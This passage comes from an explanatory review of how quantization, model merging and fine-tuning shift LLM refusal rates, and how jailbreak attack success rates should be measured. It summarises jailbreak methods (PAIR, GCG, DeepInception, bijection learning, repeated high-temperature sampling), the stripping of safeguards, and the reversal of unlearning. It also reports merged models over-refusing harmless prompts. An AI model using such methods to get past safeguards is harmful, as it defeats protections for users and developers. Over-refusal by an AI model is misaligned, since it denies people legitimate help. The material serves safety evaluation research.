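| Random noise (three builds) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The six shuffled and random builds average +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, neither clearly different from zero. Scaling the actual error changed the effect almost in proportion, and reversing the error flipped the sign of the estimated effect. The two reversed results aren't significant on their own, but each differs clearly from the result for the actual build. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error and not just on its size.

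A simple approximation accounts for most of the table. Suppose that compliance changes in proportion to how far the weights move along some direction d, so that

shift ≈ d·E

The shift is proportional to E, so reversing the sign of E reverses the shift. Random errors point along d as often as against it, so their effects average to nearly zero, though any one effect may be large.

On this account, rounding errors are not special. One of the random-noise versions of Llama complied 6.5 points more often than the original, which is more than sampling error would explain, and reversing that noise would probably have reversed its effect. The experiment establishes that a shift is specific to a particular build, but it doesn't show that rounding in general pushes refusals up or down. Llama's results hint at a general tendency, since its three shuffled builds averaged a shift of −4.8 points, about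 half the real one, but six builds per model are too few to settle that.

Kaya found that two builds of the same model at the same bit width can behave differently, which is consistent with each build having its own error.

| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, start supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, round-to-nearest | 8.50 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
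| 4-bit, round-to-nearest | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 (a 4-bit floating-point format) | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |

AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen but not in Llama, and Q4_K_M didn't significantly shift either model. Q4_K_M's extra half bit per weight doesn't explain its lack of a significant shift, because a round-to-nearest build of Qwen with groups of 32 also uses 5 bits per weight and still shifted by 4.1 points.

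### Opposite results for the same model

The two studies can be compared directly on Llama-3.2-3B. In Kadadekar's data, the AWQ build refused 22.7 points less often than its baseline and the GPTQ build 20.9 points less often. In Kaya's, the AWQ build showed no significant shift, and the GPTQ build became safer, complying with jailbreak prompts 5.2 points less often.

The software is the most likely reason, since Kaya's builds used the same software as their baseline and Kadadekar's apparently didn't. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds may also have used different group sizes and calibration data from Kaya's. If rounding effects are as specific as Kaya's results suggest, those differences alone could change the sign, though it would be surprising if they produced 20-point drops with both methods. The starting model may differ too, because Kadadekar's label "llama3.2-3b" could refer to either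 Meta's pretrained model or its chat model.

Some of the gap may come from differences between the tests. Kadadekar used plain harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark along with some jailbreaks, while Kaya tested the AWQ and GPTQ builds of this model only on jailbreak prompts. Kadadekar counted refusals, apparently by keyword, whereas Kaya used a judge to assess whether the reply did what the user wanted. A rambling reply with no apology would lower Kadadekar's refusal rate without raising Kaya's compliance rate.

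The studies agree about Q4_K_M, and for that format both ran the quantized build and the baseline in llama.cpp. Kadadekar found changes of less than three points in six models, and Kaya found no significant shift in two models.

### Other audits

In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the damage from quantization before proposing a way to repair it. Under an attack that changes how the model samples its tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 25.1% at 16 bits and 42.4% after 4-bit AWQ. They also report an ASR of 0.3% before quantization, but that is for the model's default settings and shouldn't be compared with the 42.4%. Across the six settings they report, 4-bit AWQ raised the ASR by 4.5 to 17.3 points for Llama and by 5.7 to 7.5 points for Google's Gemma-7B.

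Those increases are still large, but 8-bit AWQ produced increases almost as large, up to 15.9 points for Llama. Rounding steps are 17 times smaller at 8 bits than at 4, so if rounding caused the harm, it should have nearly disappeared. Neither Kaya nor Kadadekar found anything comparable at 8 bits. The original and AWQ builds may therefore have differed in something besides rounding.

Chen and colleagues also tested three methods that train the model while quantizing it or afterwards. With harmless training conversations, these gave 4-bit Llama models an ASR of 16.9% to 42.3%. They didn't train a 16-bit model on the same conversations, so the effect of quantization can't be separated from that of ordinary fine-tuning, which can also weaken refusals. They did train a 16-bit model on ten harmful examples, and it reached an ASR of 50.0%, compared with 71.2% to 85.3% for the 4-bit models trained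 on the same examples. The 8-bit models were nearly as bad, at 65.4% to 83.2%, so the way these methods train the model may matter more than the number of bits.

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) is the widest audit, covering 66 quantized variants of four models on four safety benchmarks. No method was consistently the safest across models, benchmarks and bit widths. Methods designed for a particular bit width did best at that width, such as AWQ at 4 bits and AQLM at 2, and methods that involve training, such as QLoRA, tended to be less safe. People labelled only 4,268 replies, which is four complete sets of answers to the team's own 1,067 questions, so most of the scores come from an automated judge.

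A later paper, *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), found much smaller effects for AWQ and GPTQ than Kadadekar did. In Gemma-7B, the share of safe replies to English jailbreak prompts rose by 0.7 points with AWQ and 0.5 with GPTQ. In Llama-3.1-8B, it fell by 2.6 points with AWQ and 4.6 with GPTQ, but these falls could be due to chance because the standard deviation of Llama's score was about 3 points even before quantization.

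Evidence on larger models is scarce. Kadadekar's largest models had about 7 billion weights, but people routinely run 4-bit builds of models several times that size. The most relevant recent experiment, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), compressed the KV cache (the model's temporary record of the conversation so far) rather than the weights. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-Small-24B refused 98.5% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 98.1% uncompressed, and the rate for Mixtral-8x7B, which has about 47 billion weights, stayed at 72.7%. At 2 bits, Mixtral's rate fell to 6.5%. This suggests that larger models can also tolerate moderate compression and fail under extreme compression, but a 4-bit cache introduces different errors from 4-bit weights.

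### What bit width and quality can predict

Bit width is a reasonable guide to how many individual answers will change. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports on a small model that makes classification decisions rather than chatting. Rounding changed 0.5% of its decisions at 8 bits, 5.4% at 4 and 15.3% at 3, and most of these had been close calls. It also cites a formula from Zekun Wu and colleagues, who studied 16 language models. Let m be the margin by which a model prefers one decision, such as refusing, over the alternative. After quantization the margin becomes roughly

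m′ ≈ cm + b

where c is usually below 1. If c were 0.8 and b were −0.3, a firm refusal with a margin of 3 would drop to 2.1 and survive, but a hesitant one with a margin of 0.2 would drop to −0.14 and turn into compliance. A test made up of blatant requests that the model firmly refuses may therefore show little change where jailbreak prompts show a lot.

Quantization can change individual answers without changing the overall refusal rate. With a 4-bit cache, 10.6% of Mixtral's refusals turned into compliance, but its refusal rate stayed the same because as many answers changed from compliance to refusal. Kaya likewise found that Q4_K_M changed the labels of 15.8% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies and 11.5% of Llama-3.2-3B's without significantly changing either model's refusal rate.

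At 8 bits, net shifts in refusals are usually too small to detect, with the AWQ results from Chen and colleagues as the main exception. At 2 and 3 bits, losses are common. In another test by Chen and colleagues, the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat under AWQ rose from 17.4% at 4 bits to 29.5% at 3 and 38.6% at 2. At 4 bits, which most people use to fit a model on a home computer, knowing the bit width isn't enough to predict whether refusals will rise, fall or stay the same. Q4_K_M has the best record so far, but only in small models.

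Quality checks catch broken builds. Kaya measured the probability each build assigned to the 16-bit model's own replies to harmless prompts. The failed GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B was off by 9.3 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability), compared with 0.14 for the standard 4-bit build. Among builds that worked, the same measure did not predict changes in refusals. MXFP4 lost more than any other working format in all three models, but left Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour unchanged when the start was supplied. The version of Llama with half the rounding error lost only 0.005 nats per token, probably too little for an ordinary quality check to detect, yet its compliance with jailbreak prompts was already 5.8 points lower. The MXFP4 and Llama results therefore support Kadadekar's central claim, that retained quality can't replace a safety test, without relying on the disputed AWQ and GPTQ results.

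## Do merged models inherit the safety of their parents?

A merged model's safety often falls between that of its parents, as one might expect of a model made by arithmetic on their weights. But researchers have also made merges that were less safe than either parent, and some that were safer than both.

### How the recipes combine weights

Linear interpolation mixes two models, A and B, in a chosen proportion:

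W = (1 − λ)A + λB

With λ = 0.5, each merged weight is the average of the two originals. Task arithmetic instead adds the fine-tunes' changes to their shared parent. The two methods are identical when they mix a parent P with its own fine-tune F, because (1 − λ)P + λF equals P + λ(F − P), so the merge keeps a fraction λ of what the fine-tuning changed.

Suppose two fine-tunes share a base model. Fine-tune A has learned to refuse jailbreak prompts, and fine-tune B has learned chemistry. Suppose also that only two weights matter, and that a model refuses jailbreak prompts when its first weight is at least 0.55.

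| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Shared parent | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tune A (refusals) | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tune B (chemistry) | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Average of A and B | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Task arithmetic, both λ = 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| TIES | 0.56 | 0.30 |

The averaged model loses A's refusals, even though B never learned to comply with harmful requests. B's first weight stayed near its old value, so averaging moved A's first weight back towards that value.

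TIES is designed to prevent such losses. It discards each fine-tune's smallest changes, which here removes B's −0.02. If the remaining changes to a weight have opposite signs, it adds up the positive and negative changes separately and keeps only those with the larger total magnitude. This preserves the refusals in this example, but if B had changed the first weight by −0.12, TIES would have kept B's change and discarded A's. DARE, which people often combine with TIES, drops changes at random and scales up the rest.

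SLERP follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but the arc is almost straight when the models are closely related. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two fine-tunes of Google's Gemma-3-1B whose weights were so similar that SLERP gave nearly the same results as plain averaging.

Their experiment also shows large weight changes overwriting small ones. One fine-tuned model graded the harmfulness of medical requests with 77.0% accuracy, and the other refused 88.0% of jailbreak prompts. Merging them by four different methods produced models that still refused 81% to 85% of the jailbreaks, but none graded more than 12.9% of the medical requests correctly. Random guessing among four grades would be right about 25% of the time, so the merged models probably gave no grade in most cases. Fine-tuning for refusal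 had changed each layer's weights four to five times as much as fine-tuning for grading. Shrinking the refusal training set to match did not restore the grading under three of the four methods, so the size of the changes may not be the whole explanation.

### Which parent is the reference?

Whether a merged model counts as a safety regression can depend on which parent it is compared with. In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) merged a safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reasoning model of the same size. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the safety parent scored 0.08 and the reasoning parent scored 0.46 (lower is safer).

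| Merge | Score | Against the safer parent | Against the parents' average | Against the less safe parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.31 | +0.23 | +0.04 | −0.15 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.40 | +0.32 | +0.13 | −0.06 |

The linear merge is a large regression, a slight regression or an improvement, depending on which column's baseline it is compared with. Someone replacing the safety-trained parent with the merge needs the comparison with that parent. The parents' average is a weaker standard because it doesn't correspond to a model anyone could have used instead. Comparing the merge with the shared base can show whether it kept any of the safety training, but a pretrained base may look safe only because it rambles.

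A merged model may even score as more harmful than both of its parents. On Safety-Tuned, another of the team's tests, the parents had harmfulness scores of 1.18 and 1.91, and their linear merge scored 2.08.

A broken merge can get the best safety score. The TIES and DARE merges scored 0.02 and 0.00 on HarmBench, but they solved fewer than 1% of a set of school maths problems, while their parents solved 69% and 87%. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Parameter Arithmetic* that several standard merging recipes made models repeat themselves in almost every answer to such problems, though the parents rarely did. A judge will usually mark a repetitive answer as harmless.

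### What gets merged matters more than how

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, ran the largest of these comparisons, with 120 merges. They merged each of three chat models with either a maths fine-tune or an uncensored one, using four merging methods and five values of λ. They sent each merge 400 HarmBench requests and counted an attack as successful only if two judge models both classified the reply as harmful.

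| Chat model | ASR before merging | With maths | With uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | as low as 7% | up to 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | as low as 9% | up to 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51–65% with either addition | 51–65% with either addition |

Results from the four methods differed by at most 3.5 points, while the choice of chat model and of added skill changed them by tens of points. Most of the apparent improvement from adding maths came from the judges misjudging replies to requests for copyrighted text. Harmless additions could also make a model less safe. When the team merged Qwen with a model fine-tuned on Alpaca's everyday requests, its attack success rate rose from 20% to 28%.

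Merges can also inherit weaknesses that plain requests don't reveal. On a sample of 50 requests, an automated jailbreak attack raised the ASR of one Qwen maths merge from 10% to 28% and that of the unmerged chat model from 24% to 48%, so merging hadn't created the weakness.

Lin and colleagues merged a safety-trained model with a reasoning model, each with 32 billion weights, and report that the result was safer than both parents on all seven of their safety benchmarks, including HarmBench. They copied each weight from one parent or the other instead of averaging the two.

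Merges can over-refuse too. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, the merges refused 19% to 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the original Gemma model. *SLIM* (2026), which proposes another merging method, tested 54 merges on 940 harmless prompts and used a balanced score:

(R_h + 100 − R_b) / 2

Here R_h is the percentage of harmful prompts the model refuses, and R_b is the percentage of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses every prompt or none of them scores 50.

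### Mixing towards a safer or a less safe model

Merging can restore safety that fine-tuning has damaged. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the chat model Llama-3-8B on patient-doctor conversations. The model's ASR on the HEx-PHI requests rose from 1.2% to 38.9%. Linear interpolation with the original chat model lowered the ASR to 4.1%, with no loss of medical performance. On three other tasks, the merged model was also safer than the fine-tuned one, though less safe than the original.

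SLERP reduced the medical model's ASR only to 24.3%, which is surprising if SLERP and linear interpolation are nearly the same for related models. Farn and colleagues chose λ separately for each method based on task performance, so the two merges may have kept different shares of the fine-tuning. But they also report that ASR rose faster with λ under SLERP, which a different choice of λ wouldn't explain.

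Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged a chat model back towards its pretrained base. Chat models tend to be overconfident, and the team wanted to recover the base model's closer match between confidence and accuracy. They tested Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B on ToxiGen, a test about hateful statements on which higher scores are safer, and on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge.

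| Share of chat model | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 10% | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0% (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |

Hazardous knowledge barely changed, which makes sense if the models acquired it in pretraining. ToxiGen scores fell sharply as soon as the merge contained 10% of the base model. Yet the same Gemma merge scored 76.2% on an instruction-following test, close to the chat model's 77.1%. Such an abrupt drop in ToxiGen scores might come partly from a difference in how the team ran the chat models and the merges, such as the prompt format.

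It's also unclear what the ToxiGen scores measure. Hu and colleagues describe the test as measuring toxic output, but the standard version in the software they used has the model judge whether a given statement is hateful. Gemma's constant score of 43.2 would fit a model that gives the same answer every time. If they used the standard version, the merged models became worse at recognizing hate speech but may not have produced more of it.

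### Is the public base model a safety floor?

Hu and colleagues argue that merging a base model with its chat model adds no new risk, because the base model is already public and the merge is at least as safe as the base alone. They therefore treat the base as a "safety floor".

The argument is persuasive in the case of a determined misuser, who can remove a chat model's safeguards anyway. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measured the effect of removing safeguards by comparing Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 chat models with copies without them. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while the copies without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

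Researchers have estimated a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its accuracy on multiple-choice questions by its compliance rate. A model with 80% accuracy would score 0.04 at 5% compliance and 0.76 at 95%. In their tests, the gap between original models and those stripped of refusals widened with size, because larger models know more. The score is only a proxy, since a model that answers multiple-choice questions correctly can't necessarily give usable instructions. Still, somebody who can get a stripped chat model gains little from a merge with slightly weaker refusals.

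However, these measurements support a different floor from the one Hu and colleagues propose. The misuser's best alternative is the stripped chat model, which follows instructions far better than the base model. Gemma's base model scored 19.4% on the instruction-following test and the 90% merge scored 76.2%, so the merge could be much more useful to a misuser.

The arithmetic also doesn't guarantee that a merge will be at least as safe as the base. All nine Qwen merges in the sweep scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the base on ToxiGen, although Hu and colleagues write that no merge was less safe. Differences that small could be due to chance, but Yang and colleagues' linear merge was clearly worse than both its parents on one test. Researchers have also shown harmful behaviour that appears only after merging. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as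 one reason merges are hard to validate.

The argument fails altogether for a deployer who relies on the chat model's behaviour. Suppose a school runs a homework helper on the Gemma chat model and switches to the 90% merge because it is less overconfident. If the merge is worse at handling hateful content, the pupils are worse off, even though a still worse model was already available for download. Hu and colleagues warn that anyone using such a merge should test its safety thoroughly first.

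### Fine-tune, merge, then quantize

The evidence suggests that a tester cannot reliably predict the combined effect of successive changes by measuring each one separately and summing the shifts. Most of this evidence is about changes to a model's knowledge rather than its refusals.

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested 417 combinations of compression, edits to individual facts, and unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge). Compression often weakened the other changes, and the order mattered. Edits generally worked better when made before GPTQ quantization but after AWQ. Scores on a general knowledge test were a poor indicator of whether an earlier change still worked.

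Quantization can restore most of the knowledge that unlearning removed. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), unlearning methods designed to preserve general usefulness left models with an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision, but 83% after 4-bit quantization. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that these methods change each weight only slightly, so most weights round to the same value as before unlearning. However, the unlearning method in *KUDA* (2026) held up after 4-bit quantization, including on WMDP.

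The same rounding could erase a small safety repair, or small damage from fine-tuning. Merging makes this more likely, because averaging shrinks each fine-tune's changes. Suppose a 4-bit format has levels at 0.10 and 0.15, and fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.10 to 0.14. Quantizing the fine-tune gives 0.15, so the change survives. Averaging the fine-tune with its parent gives 0.12, so half the change survives. Quantizing that average gives 0.10, which erases the change. Tests of the quantized fine-tune and of the unquantized merge would both miss this loss.

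Developers can also design later changes to offset earlier ones. *Q-realign* (2026) describes a quantization method that restores safety lost in fine-tuning. A developer who used it could publish a 4-bit build that was safer than the 16-bit fine-tune it came from.

Two builds made from the same model and LoRA adapter may also differ. The adapter can run on top of an already quantized model, or its maker can merge it into the full-precision weights and quantize the result. *DurableUn* (2026) found that these two arrangements behaved differently in its tests of unlearning. Kaya's experiments suggest the same for refusals, since the shifts depended on the particular rounding errors, which any earlier change to the weights alters. The maker of a quantized merge therefore has to test the exact file that users will run.

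## What does an attack success rate measure, and when can two be compared?

Most of the studies described so far report an attack success rate (ASR) or a similar measure. The attack, the number of attempts and the judge all affect this figure. As a result, two equally safe models can have ASRs that differ by tens of percentage points, and a variant that has lost some of its safeguards can have the same ASR as its parent.

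### Goals, attempts and how to combine them

Despite its name, an ASR usually measures the share of goals that an attacker achieves, rather than the share of attacks that work. A goal is something the attacker wants from the model, such as a phishing email, and a tester may make several attempts at each one. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common definition, which amounts to

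ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₜ J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ)

Here n is the number of goals, qᵢ is the i-th goal, yᵢₜ is the model's reply on the t-th of up to K attempts, and J is the judge's verdict, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The maximum is 1 if any attempt succeeded, so a goal counts the same whether one of a hundred replies was harmful or all of them were.

Extra attempts raise this rate even if the model stays the same. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

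1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% in one attempt and about 60% in 90. The table compares a parent that complies 1% of the time with a variant that complies 2% of the time.

| Attempts per goal | Parent's ASR | Variant's ASR | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.3% | 8.7 |
| 90 | 59.5% | 83.8% | 24.2 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 0.7 |

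The variant is twice as likely to comply on each attempt, but a tester could report a difference of 1 point, 24 points or almost nothing, depending on the number of attempts. A margin of, say, 3 points means little unless the tester also fixes that number.

In practice, some goals are much harder to achieve than others. Suppose one model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80, while a second complies with each of the 100 one time in five. With one attempt per request, both have an attack success rate of about 20%. With 49 attempts per request, where one success is enough, the first still scores 20% and the second scores almost 100%.

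In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models, 49 times under each of 49 sampling settings. The single-attempt attack success rate (ASR) stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 ASR, which counts a request as successful if any of its 49 attempts succeeds, rose with temperature because requests that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally. Fine-tuning or quantization could conceivably have the same effect, and a test with one attempt per request would miss it.

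A tester can also count a goal as achieved only if all K attempts succeed, which gives a success rate of p^K. With p = 80% and ten attempts, the usual rule, which requires only one success, gives almost 100%, while the strict rule gives 11%. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, argue for the strict rule after finding that a prompt from an attack with a published ASR of 80% worked on their own target only five times in ten.

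Researchers tested four attacks on five models. Counting an attack as successful only if the judge called the response harmful ten times out of ten, instead of judging it once, lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 12 to 24 percentage points. This drop disappeared when they removed the judge's randomness, so it came from the judge changing its verdicts. The attacks are also random, and rerunning one with a new seed usually changed the ASR by up to 20 points, and in one set-up by 50. The paper gives the number of prompts as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another. With 10 prompts, a single changed verdict changes the ASR by 10 points. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same throughout.

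The right rule depends on the threat. The usual rule fits an attacker who can retry freely, because one success is enough. A company that wants to know how often its customers will see a harmful reply needs the average success rate over single attempts.

### What makes two rates comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under a threat model. The threat model specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers are likely to have, and the conditions they work under, such as how many attempts they get. Two ASRs support a conclusion about safety if they meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. For example, if more patients survive two years on a new drug than survive three years on an old one, that doesn't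 show the new drug is better. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate measures what the tester intended.

Their example of incoherence is a 2023 comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues of two attacks on a Llama 2 chat model. One attack, GCG, appends a computer-generated string of characters to the request and had an ASR of 31%. The other leaves the request unchanged, varies the sampling settings, and had an ASR of 89%. GCG got one reply per request, while the other attack got 392 (eight at each of 49 settings), from which a scoring model picked the most harmful. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two figures can't show which attack works better.

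Repeating a plain request many times can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unaltered requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had a success rate of 88% on the same requests, though that study used a different judge.

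Those 160 requests also illustrate poor validity. Chu and colleagues wrote them to break AI companies' usage policies, and the models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. One adult-content request asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, be clearly fine for two, and be borderline for seven. Answering such questions doesn't make a model unsafe, so if a fine-tune refused fewer harmless requests than its parent, a test built on this set could count the improvement as a safety regression.

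A judge that makes more mistakes on one model than on the other also makes the comparison less valid, even if both models face the same requests and attacks.

### Attempts and settings can change the result

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three models, with 50 harmful requests each. On Vicuna-7B, a fine-tune of Meta's Llama, they compared an attack that repeatedly rephrases the request with DeepInception, which hides the request in layers of fiction. At first, rephrasing had a success rate of 64% and DeepInception had 32%, but rephrasing got five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception got a single reply. When they limited both to five replies per request, the success rate was 16% for rephrasing and 66% for DeepInception.

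The limit on replies may not explain the whole reversal, because the number of starting points for rephrasing also fell from five to one. Each figure comes from a single run on 50 requests, but the 82-point swing is large and came entirely from the test procedure.

The same team sent the 50 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat without any attack. None succeeded when each request was sent once. When each was sent 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a judge model counted at least one success for 50% of the requests, and one author's informal check put the figure at about 42%. Many people run downloaded models at settings like these and can repeat a request as often as they like, so a single refusal is weak evidence of safety.

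Attacks also have settings, and authors often publish only the best result. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) proposes reporting how the ASR varies across all the settings tried. The paper tests PAIR, in which a second model keeps revising the request, and bijection learning, which teaches the target model a code and then makes the request in that code. The last column of the table gives the share of 100 requests that succeeded under at least one setting.

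| Attack and target | Settings tried | Mean ASR | Best ASR | Any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The last column exceeds the best single setting by 18 to 33 points. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal conclude that different settings break different requests, so that a defender who looks only at the best setting will miss part of the danger. They also propose a measure of how unrepresentative the best setting is:

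(best − mean) / best

It ranges from 0.31 for PAIR on Qwen3-0.6B to 0.86 for bijection learning on the same model.

The gap between the last two columns has a simpler possible explanation, which is that trying every setting means making more attempts. With three rounds of revision, PAIR's three prompt templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of the requests to Mistral-7B. If those successes were independent, at least one template would succeed on

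1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31 = 93%

of the requests. The actual figure was 88%, so the gap doesn't require the templates to have different strengths. Running the best template three times would be a fair control, but the paper doesn't report one. Its case for publishing the mean as well as the best holds up regardless.

### A baseline rate and a rate under attack

The industry consortium MLCommons measures how much an attack adds to the harm a model does anyway. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories, to eight open models. They sent each request as written and again after rewording it with known jailbreak techniques, and the same judge scored both sets of replies. The difference between the two rates is the Resilience Gap:

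Resilience Gap = unsafe rate under attack − baseline unsafe rate

Across all models and the 11 attacks in the analysis, the unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The baseline doesn't estimate how often these models give unsafe replies in ordinary use, because the team kept only requests that had drawn an unsafe reply from at least two of 12 models in a preliminary screening.

Comparing a model's rates of unsafe replies with and without an attack shows whether it was unsafe to begin with or its safeguards fail under attack. Oddly, three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. They may have detected the jailbreaks and refused, or they may have failed to interpret the reworded requests. The judge may also have failed to interpret some of the replies. The benchmark can't yet be used to distinguish between these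 explanations.

When this design is used on a variant, comparing only the gaps between baseline and attack rates can mislead. Suppose a parent's unsafe rate is 5% at baseline and 30% under attack, and its fine-tune's is 20% and 30%. The fine-tune is no better under attack and much worse without one, but it looks more resilient because its gap is 10 points and the parent's is 25. Comparing the two baseline rates, and then the two rates under attack, shows the regression.

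### Testing a variant with its parent's attacks

Many attacks search for wording that works on a particular model. If a tester develops the wording on the parent and reuses it on a fine-tune, some of it may stop working because the weights have changed, which would make the fine-tune look safer than it is. Attack settings can be just as specific. One setting of the bijection attack succeeded on 81% of requests to Mistral-7B but 1% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, on which other settings reached 17%. A parent and its variant will usually have more in common than these two unrelated models, but only testing can show how much more.

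Selecting prompts by their success on the parent also biases the comparison. Suppose 100 attack prompts each work 30% of the time on both models. The tester tries each prompt once on the parent and keeps the 30 that work. About 9 of those will work on the variant, so the ASR seems to fall from 100% to 30%. Running the selected prompts on the parent again exposes the error, because only about 9 would work there too.

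The bias can also work against the variant. MLCommons excludes models that helped to create its attacks. However, it used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate prompts for one of its 11 attacks, then tested an 8-bit build of the same model that a hosting company offers under a slightly different name. Maple, Yucel and colleagues noticed the overlap afterwards and warn that the build's Resilience Gap may be too large. They calculate that dropping the affected attack could lower the build's unsafe rate under attack, R, by at most (1 − R)/10. If R were 40%, the limit would be 6 points. In future they plan to check for matching weights rather than names.

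A tester can instead develop the attack from scratch on each model, with the same limit on attempts. This estimates the risk from an attacker who targets the variant directly, while reusing the parent's prompts estimates the risk from one who copies published jailbreaks. Both threats are realistic for variants of a popular model, but testers need a separate ASR for each.

### Changed templates and system prompts

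The maker of a fine-tune may publish it with a new chat template or a new system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before the user's request). Either can change whether the model refuses a request, even if the weights stay the same. Kadadekar reported steep falls in refusals for AWQ and GPTQ builds, and the chat template is one possible reason.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured the effect of system prompts on 13 models. They borrowed two quantities from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. Then

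d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means that it refuses more of everything.

System prompts mainly changed c, which averaged 0.55 under prompts that told the model to answer directly and 0.30 under prompts that told it to refuse harmful requests. All 13 models shifted in that direction. Average d′ varied much less, from 2.25 to 2.46 across prompt types. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%, so the same model file's safety score would differ by eight points depending on the system prompt.

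Testing both models with the same template and system prompt isolates the effect of the new weights, while testing each with the settings its maker supplies shows what users will get. A variant trained on a new template may respond badly to the old one, so the most complete comparison is to run both models under both sets of settings.

### Gibberish, floors and ceilings

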